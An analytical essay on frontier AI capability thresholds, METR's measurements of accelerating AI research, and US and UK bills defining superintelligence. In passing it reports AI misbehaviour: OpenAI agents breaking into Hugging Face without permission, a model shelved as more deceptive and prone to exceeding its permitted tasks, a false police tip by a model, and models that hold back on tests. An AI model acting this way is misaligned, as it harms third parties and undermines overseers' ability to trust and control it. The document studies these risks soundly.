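If a company waits for an incident before adding safeguards, the first serious incident may be catastrophic. The largest AI developers have therefore published *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they plan to take particular precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the people who decide when to hold back a model need the concept of superintelligence, these policies should mention it.

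### From a harm to a safeguard

A company worried about an attack that shuts down hospitals' computers starts by naming that harm and deciding it is bad enough to plan for. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The company then asks what an attacker would need from AI. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a "critical capability level" is the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes if nobody took precautions. OpenAI's top level for hacking roughly describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

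Next, the company needs a test. Testers can't let a model attack real hospitals, so they build copies of hospital networks or collect smaller hacking problems. They also have to decide what result counts as reaching the threshold, such as breaking into three copied networks out of ten. Finally, the company decides what safeguard that result requires. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

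The test and the triggering result are the hardest parts to write in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, describes four dangerous situations in some detail, but the company admits that it can't yet be very specific about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's staff therefore have to debate each case, and an outsider with a model's scores can't use the policy to determine whether the model has crossed a threshold.

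### One ability, three wordings

All three companies have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. The table paraphrases OpenAI's version from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | How fast progress would be |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI |
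| OpenAI, High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Replace any Google team working to improve AI, at similar cost | Substantially above historical rates |

Where a row has entries in both columns, meeting either one is enough. If AI doubled a company's progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold, and presumably Google DeepMind's, but would be well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

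None of these thresholds uses superintelligence as a trigger. OpenAI comes closest with a threshold that refers to a superhuman research scientist, but a system could meet it and still perform poorly in other jobs, such as running a hotel. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April 2026, still bases its thresholds on separate risks such as misuse and automated research.

In Anthropic's policy, "twice the rate" means making two years of progress in one. The policy gives the example of a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. It also doesn't mean making researchers twice as productive. A team that writes code twice as fast but still waits a week for each experiment to run will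 not make twice the progress. Anthropic clarified this in April, after readers noticed that the previous wording could refer to either progress or productivity.

The doubling describes a company's pace, which no test of a single model can measure. Two other measurements come closer to measuring it, and both are now common in arguments about automated research.

### How long a task an AI can finish

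METR's *time horizon* puts very different kinds of tasks on one scale, the time each would take a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from snippets of software work, which take a person 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. METR then ran AI models on the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its curve predicts a 50% success rate.

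A simple form of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and k is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The Decoder reported in late 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two figures give k ≈ 0.585, so we can use the formula to estimate the model's success rate at other task lengths.

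| Time a person needs | Predicted chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The same model has a time horizon of nearly five hours or about two minutes, depending on how reliable it has to be. A research lab can often accept a 50% success rate because it runs many experiments and discards the failures, but a hospital pharmacy can't.

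The horizon is not the length of time an AI can work unattended, nor does it prove that the AI can do any job made up of tasks of that length, though people often read it in these ways. The tasks are mostly software and research work with a clear right answer, whereas much of people's ordinary work can't be scored. The estimates also become less precise for longer horizons. METR's upper estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to having too little data. Measuring a horizon of a month requires writing tasks that take an expert a month and then paying experts to do them, which helps explain why Kinniment and colleagues find these abilities getting harder to measure.

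Anthropic's 2024 tests of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. About a year later, the company's best public model could do roughly half the tasks in the middle of that range.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

The most thorough outside study of a company's pace of AI R&D so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on it, with access to internal test scores and about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

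METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| The index, for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
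| The index, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, with every developer's models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last row. Anthropic's early models may have scored below their actual ability, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to popular tests less than other developers do. Points on the index may also not represent equal amounts of improvement, so another equally reasonable scale could show an increase smaller or larger than the doubling.

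METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people, not yet from AI working alone.

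Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a second measurement, made by Anthropic itself. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a piece of work, to AL5, where it does everything on its own. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person oversees the work. Anthropic estimates that 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. No area had reached AL5.

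That is a very quick rise, but 26% of the work is less than it sounds. Suppose the work that Claude leads took no time at all and everything else went on as before. Research would then speed up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

To double the pace this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. If METR is right about the doubling, most of the speedup must come from the other 74% of the work, where people still lead but Claude helps. This fits what the staff said in interviews. The share of work AI leads is therefore a poor proxy for the pace of progress, because either could rise steeply without the other changing much. Another weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings.

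### A threshold met by forecast

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. The error in the index is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

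On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the company's expected progress.

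METR's best guesses fall slightly short of the threshold. The policy compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is 1.67. If progress has tripled, which is METR's high figure, the rate without AI would be 1.4 times the old one and the ratio would be 2.1, which is enough. Anthropic's determination may therefore be right, but it depends on forecasts. Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models out of METR's public report, and the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them.

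Crossing the capability threshold did not by itself stop anything. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats from people and AI systems, pursue ambitious security research, and publish reports with outside review. The policy also makes much stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as security that could resist most states, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

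### Ability or risk as the trigger

This division dates from February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the earlier versions, in which each level of ability came with required safeguards and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The company now publishes an assessment of the overall risk from its models and weighs that risk against their benefits. It reasons that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of development.

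A model's abilities are easier to check than its risks, and harder to argue away under commercial pressure. But checking ability alone is often a mistake, because risk also depends on how the model is used. One of Anthropic's current thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have only a "moderate" capacity for acting alone and deceiving people. The same model could cross this threshold at a company that lets it train its successor but not at one that uses it to answer customers' emails.

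A trigger based on risk can also depend on what other companies do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new framework left room for releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The extra danger from a second such model may well be small, but if every company reasons this way, the most reckless one decides how much risk they all accept.

### Tests that come out too low

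A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into a system on any one attempt. A tester who lets it try once will usually see it fail. An attacker who lets it try 20 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has an 88% chance of success (1 − 0.9²⁰).

In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, including taking the best of several attempts and having the model reason step by step. It thought the resulting error was small. Of the twelve companies' policies that METR compared, seven cover the need to bring out a model's full ability. Extra attempts also do little to reveal the ability of a model that recognises tests and holds back.

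### How early to act

Since tests are imperfect and safeguards take time to build, a company needs to act before a model reaches the dangerous level. The margin it needs is:

margin = pace of improvement × (time between tests + time to build safeguards)

Suppose a model's score on some dangerous skill rises 1 point a month (the numbers here are invented). The company tests every three months and takes five months to build a safeguard, so it should start building when the score is 8 points below the danger level. If the score starts rising twice as fast, the company needs a 16-point margin. If it kept the 8-point margin, it would finish the safeguard four months too late.

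Anthropic's first policy included such a buffer, meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. A year later, the company conceded that its methods didn't let it confidently predict how much a model would improve over that range. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels in certain areas.

For automated research the delay is worse, because a rise in test scores shows only how fast research was going some months earlier. In late October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. This delay is a good argument for letting forecasts count toward a threshold, as Anthropic does, even though outsiders can't check them.

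### Companies as their own judges

In each case so far, the company that wants to sell the model has also decided whether the model crossed a capability threshold. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April update an improvement but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached its old threshold for automated research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

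Outside review helps only as far as readers can see the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative in its November assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up in AI development would show other companies how to achieve it. He is probably right, though a company with valuable trade secrets would have reason to make this argument even if it were wrong. A government could address the problem by reading the full version, and thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

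### Counting computation instead

Regulators who distrust companies' tests can count the arithmetic that went into training. A common rule of thumb is:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just below 10²⁵, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would exceed that level.

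A company knows how much computation it will use to train a model before training starts, and the model can't lower that number by holding back on tests. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, noted in October 2025 that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, the best score had risen from about 5% to about 25% since January. METR also found that faster growth in compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a regulator who watched only for a jump in computation would have missed it. The count also excludes the computation used to run a model after training, so it is the same for one copy as for ten thousand.

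Compute works reasonably well for choosing which models to examine. It says very little about what the examiners will find.

### What held models back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. This let them repair their own software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had indeed jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

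Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. So Anthropic based one of the year's most important release decisions on a measured skill that its written thresholds didn't cover. The restriction was in effect temporary. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The underlying ability was still there, but new safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

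OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a threshold for hacking ability. In August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level, where earlier models had only been High. When OpenAI adopted the framework in 2025, it hadn't yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. The break-in showed what OpenAI's agents would actually do with hacking skills, while the threshold concerned what Astra might be able to do.

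A month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's conduct alone. On September 28, Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do. These are propensities, which a capability threshold doesn't measure. OpenAI could have released a more honest model with exactly the same abilities. In November, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

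Neither company needed to decide whether its model was superintelligent. Knowing only that Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra were both extremely capable would not have been enough to predict that one needed a restricted list of users and the other needed more training.

CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on November 30 Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on its successors.

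### Where automated research may lead

That waiting period is hard to explain by the harm AI research does on its own, since an AI that writes better training code hurts nobody by doing so. Defenders of the concept of superintelligence can reply that companies set thresholds for automated research largely because such research may produce it.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* updates Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Perhaps a few dozen people drive the most important advances in AI, and a company with an AI that matched them could run thousands or millions of copies of it. OpenAI warned in its original 2023 framework that the resulting burst of progress could be too fast for people to anticipate and react to. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that each round leaves less time to check a model before it starts work on the next one.

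Whether progress compounds depends on a race between two quantities. Each new model speeds up research, but the next improvement may also be harder to find:

time for the next model = time for the last one × (increase in difficulty ÷ increase in speed)

Suppose the first model takes 12 months to develop, and each model doubles the speed of research. If each model takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the next three take about 7, 4 and 3 months, and the total stays under 30 months however many models follow. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, the next three take about 15, 19 and 23 months, so progress slows even though AI does more of the research every year. Real research also has to wait for chips and experiments, so the times couldn't shrink to zero.

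METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic's threshold also addresses whether progress will continue, since it requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The threshold is meant to anticipate future dangers, as the reply says, but those dangers need not come from superintelligence. Anthropic says it is concerned that the other threats on its list, and some not listed, could develop very quickly. A model that helps design new biological weapons would be a disaster if it arrived a year before the safeguards for it, even if it were bad at everything else.

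Superintelligence matters more to the question of how far the process could go. Two people might accept all of METR's figures and still disagree about this, because measurements of today's models don't settle it. Someone who expects abilities to level off near those of the best human experts, so that people can still check most of the work, would support only a short delay. Someone who thinks they will go far beyond that level within a few models would support a long one.

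Amodei's 14-day waiting period hardly matters while a new model takes a year to build, but it would become a useful limit if development sped up. If building a model ever took only two weeks, the wait would double that time. However fast building became, a chain in which each new model helps to build the next could produce no more than about 26 models a year. Applying the rule requires deciding only which models advance the frontier, not how intelligent they are.

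## How proposed laws define superintelligence

Anthropic set its waiting period itself and can drop it at any time. But people can go to prison for breaking a law, so a law against superintelligence has to make clear which systems it bans. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have introduced three bills that define superintelligence, and none has passed. One definition requires three traits together, another requires either of two, and the third doesn't mention intelligence.

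### Three traits together

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September of that year. To count as superintelligence under their bill, an AI must have all of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
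- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The second trait alone is roughly what most people mean by AGI. The definition requires all three traits, so it resembles Aguirre's account of the worst danger, and developers can stay outside the definition by leaving out any one trait.

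The words about modification make that harder. If a company uses a software setting to stop an agent from changing itself, somebody else could reverse it, so the agent would still qualify. The bill doesn't define "easily". The word presumably covers an afternoon's work by one engineer but not a $50 million training run, and the cases in between are unclear. The third trait is also easy to meet, because a system need only "potentially" have an ability that "could plausibly" get round human control. A good coding agent with a copy of its own software might already meet that condition.

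The bill doesn't use this definition as the basis for a criminal trial, a purpose it would serve poorly. Its duties apply to anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, superintelligent or not. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. The fine for refusing, or for releasing a system without complying, would be at least $1 million a day.

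The concept of superintelligence affects only what the department tells Congress. The department would assess whether the systems it tests could become superintelligent and suggest ways to prevent or manage this, "including potential nationalization". Congress can reasonably ask about a vaguely defined danger when nobody's guilt depends on the answer. The department would test for more specific behavior, such as deceiving operators, threatening critical infrastructure, or operating "beyond the scope intended" by the people in charge. Haiku's false tip to the Philadelphia police would probably fit the last description.

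### Either of two abilities

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, want to ban superintelligence outright. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, before its full text was available, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23. Between those dates, the sponsors changed how they described the bill's definition of superintelligence. The first column below comes from Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and the second from their later press release, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

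| | September 3 | September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people, the AI must | "match or exceed" them | "exceed" them |
| Across | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Or it must be able to | Disempower humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

Even on September 3, the sponsors' definitions were inconsistent. That day's press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", which excludes systems that only match it.

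The first wording would have banned AGI. Karnofsky's hypothetical remote workers can do whatever a person can do at a computer and no more, and they would have been illegal just for being as good as people. Under the second wording, a court would have to decide whether these workers could disempower humanity, which depends on how many copies there are and whether they cooperate.

But neither version specifies which people the AI has to match or exceed, and that could matter more than the change of verb. Suppose testers compare a system with trained people in ten fields, and it scores at these percentiles: 99, 97, 95, 90, 85, 70, 60, 50, 50 and 20.

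| Human standard | Fields where it matches or exceeds people | Fields where it exceeds them |
|---|---|---|
| The median trained person | 9 | 7 |
| The 90th percentile | 4 | 3 |
| The best person alive | 0 | 0 |

If "most" means more than half, the system is superintelligent by the first standard but not by the other two, whichever verb the law uses. Changing "a broad range" to "most" could also change the result, since four fields out of ten might be a broad range but aren't most of them.

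The second half of the definition depends on whether the system could take control, not on how it compares with people, so it describes something close to takeover-capable AI. Because the two halves are joined by "or", a developer has to avoid building a system that meets either one. Removing a system's ability to act alone, for instance, would not stop it from meeting the first half.

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers who recklessly break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that companies could lose their right to operate. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and that the House version generally defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵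 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal figure. Companies couldn't train, modify or fine-tune these systems during the pause. Read literally, this would stop them from training a model to refuse dangerous requests more often.

Republicans controlled Congress when the sponsors introduced the bill, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. Democrats won both houses on November 3, as HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports, and one of the bill's original backers called for a pause and a ban on the first day of the new Congress. Unfinished bills lapse in January, so supporters would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

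### Power over the authorities

The British bill defines superintelligence by power, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, though its drafters were probably not following their advice. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on September 8, 2026. Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, an AI system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

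This definition doesn't require the system to be clever, to be good at more than one thing, or to act alone. The bill uses the word "independently" when it defines certain dangerous skills, but not when it defines superintelligence, so a tool that a human attacker directs could qualify.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent also depends on how well the authorities can defend themselves. An AI that can break into the radio network every police force uses may stop counting if the police install a backup it can't reach. It could count again if they closed the backup to save money. A developer outside the government would have trouble knowing whether a system counts, because the details of such defences are often secret. Yet an individual who intentionally or recklessly helps to develop a superintelligent system could face life in prison, and a company could face a fine of £18 million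 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

ControlAI has also backed a much narrower definition. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a separate proposal that defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition again includes autonomy, and it requires a system to meet all three conditions.

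The bill has little chance of becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that bills from individual MPs rarely pass because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government won't support this one but is open to narrower measures on national security.

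### Three invented systems

Three imaginary systems show how much the definitions differ. The first is a research agent that does most kinds of intellectual work as well as a typical professional and can run a project for weeks, but can't change its own code or training. The second is a program that can shut down a country's power grid and do nothing else. The third is better than the best experts at nearly everything and runs on a computer with no network connection.

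| System | Hawley–Blumenthal | Sanders–Casar | UK bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | No, unless self-modification is easy to add | Yes under the September 3 wording, doubtful under the later one | Probably not |
| Power-grid program | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| Offline superhuman system | Yes, if it could rewrite itself | Yes | Doubtful |

Whether the research agent counts as superintelligence under Hawley–Blumenthal depends on how "easily" is read. An agent that can do most intellectual work can probably write software, so giving it access to its own code might be enough for it to meet the definition. Under the later Sanders–Casar wording, the answer depends on whether the law compares the agent with professionals, whom it matches, or with ordinary adults, whom it exceeds in most professional subjects.

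The grid program isn't broad enough to meet the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. It probably falls outside the Sanders–Casar definition too, since a long blackout could kill many people but would hardly destroy humanity or end human control. A blackout would certainly damage Britain's security, but the British bill requires the damage to happen *because* the system can defeat the authorities, and whoever runs the power grid isn't on the list of authorities. Prosecutors could argue that a government without electricity is ineffective. The defence could answer that the government became ineffective as a result of the damage, so this can't have caused it.

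Bostrom would call only the offline system superintelligent. The Sanders–Casar definition covers it whether or not it is connected. The Hawley–Blumenthal definition would probably cover it too if it could rewrite itself, since connecting it to a network is an easy modification. The British bill has no similar wording about modification, so a court would have to decide whether an isolated system "can" damage national security, perhaps by persuading the people who consult it, or could do so only if somebody connected it.

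Disconnecting a system is one of the easiest ways to make it safer, and the proposed US department could order this for dangerous systems. But under the Sanders–Casar bill, disconnecting a superintelligent system wouldn't make it legal, because the bill's definition of superintelligence doesn't take access into account. The department would still have to supervise the system's destruction.

### Banning the steps before it

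Both bans go well beyond their definitions of superintelligence by also covering *precursor capabilities*, abilities that a law regulates because they could lead to more dangerous ones. The Sanders–Casar bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, as Del Schlangen explains in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them, including inside a company.

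The first on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. HK01 names several others: evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and recursive self-improvement. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, yet Casar has since pointed to the bill when asked how a ban on it would work.

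Schlangen's main criticism is that the list covers AI that already exists. The sponsors claim in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If both claims are true, the leading companies would break the law as soon as it took effect.

The companies could contest the details, since a press release isn't a legal finding. They could dispute whether a model that leads 26% of the work, as Anthropic estimates, can be said to "automate" research, or whether doubling the pace of progress would "greatly accelerate" it. They would have more trouble disputing the point about cyberattacks, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone's permission. Schlangen is probably right that the ban would reach some present systems, but the sponsors seem to want this. In the same press release, Casar promises that the bill would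 "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, including the capacity of AI to develop new AI in place of people. The remaining objection is that a bill named after superintelligence would mostly affect systems that almost nobody calls superintelligent.

One argument for acting this early is that a ban on the finished product would be hard to enforce. A regulator that discovers an AI able to disempower humanity may be too late to have it destroyed. Automated research could also shorten the warning, because it might compress years of progress into months, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* If regulators needed nine months to turn a discovery into an enforceable order, and progress ran eight times as fast as it does today, AI would advance by the equivalent of six years at today's pace before the order took effect.

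Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, are among those who signed the paper in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. They accept that a shortage of computing power, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent such an explosion. They propose placing auditors inside the companies and making companies report how much of their research AI does. Governments could then limit the pace of progress or stop a dangerous experiment. This would target the same precursor as Sanders and Casar's proposal, but would allow AI research that turned out to be harmless.

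That matters because precursors are often useful in themselves. The hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview also let selected organisations repair their software. A ban on possessing such a system would deny it to defenders in the United States, while attackers could still use one from abroad.

The British bill is more graduated, at least on paper.

| Type of precursor | What it covers | What the bill would do |
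|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Make designated suppliers record who gets it, how much, and for what purpose if they know |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Make developers take precautions against "material" improvements |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Ban it, with the same penalties as for superintelligence |

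The skills count only if a system can use them without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to publish which dangers each precaution is meant to prevent and their evidence that it would work, and review this at least every six months. Developers would learn far more from this than from the words "could lead to".

But other clauses undo some of this care. ControlAI's draft treats any activity designed to materially improve one of the skills as helping to develop superintelligence, which can bring a life sentence. If the improvement was accidental, the law would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, although prosecutors would still have to show that the developer had been careless about that risk. Because hacking and programming overlap so much, a company that improved a programming assistant might also make it better at hacking. To address such cases, the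 draft would have ministers require developers to identify and manage harmless abilities that could carry over to dangerous ones. That requirement could cover a large share of AI development.

If these bans on precursors worked, companies would rarely develop systems that came close to meeting the definition of superintelligence. The definition would still matter in the British bill, because ministers could add a new skill to the list only if getting better at it indicated that a system was closer to superintelligence, which under that bill means closer to being able to defeat the authorities.

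### One word for all AI

While these lawmakers were trying to narrow the meaning of "superintelligence", the US government was widening it. On September 22, 2026, the day before Sanders introduced the ban, Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and announced that federal documents would use "super" instead. In the same speech, he said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* comments that he seemed unaware of the word's existing meaning in AI.

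An executive order that month told federal agencies to use the new name, "super intelligence," for all AI, so in their documents the term now covers even spam filters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has had a general web page on AI since 2017, and by September 30 the page was titled *Super intelligence*. It describes the agency's work on testing, guidelines and standards.

The order wouldn't change what the bills prohibit, because each contains its own definition, which a court would use. It could still confuse voters. Somebody who has read that a hospital uses super intelligence to examine X-rays, and then hears that Congress may ban superintelligence, could reasonably conclude that Congress wants to ban the X-ray software. Opinion polls on a ban will be harder to interpret for the same reason.

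### Whether a vague line can hold

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* does not define the term precisely, but its call for a prohibition has won support from people including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known researchers in the field, as CBS News notes. The argument for a coordinated prohibition is that even developers who fear superintelligence may keep building it, because stopping alone would let a rival build it first. Staff at competing companies, including researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, according to the Los Angeles Times.

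The table shows the problem for one of two identical companies. Higher numbers are better for it, and all of them are invented.

| | Its rival stops | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 3 | 0 |
| It continues | 4 | 1 |

Continuing is better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they stopped. A prohibition can fix this if the expected penalty for continuing is larger than the gain:

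chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > 1

With a penalty of 5, the chance of being penalized has to be above 20% for the companies to stop. Suppose regulators discover half of all violations. If the law is clear and courts agree with the regulators in 80% of those cases, the chance is 40%, and both companies stop. If the definition is so vague that courts agree only 30% of the time, the chance is 15%, and both continue.

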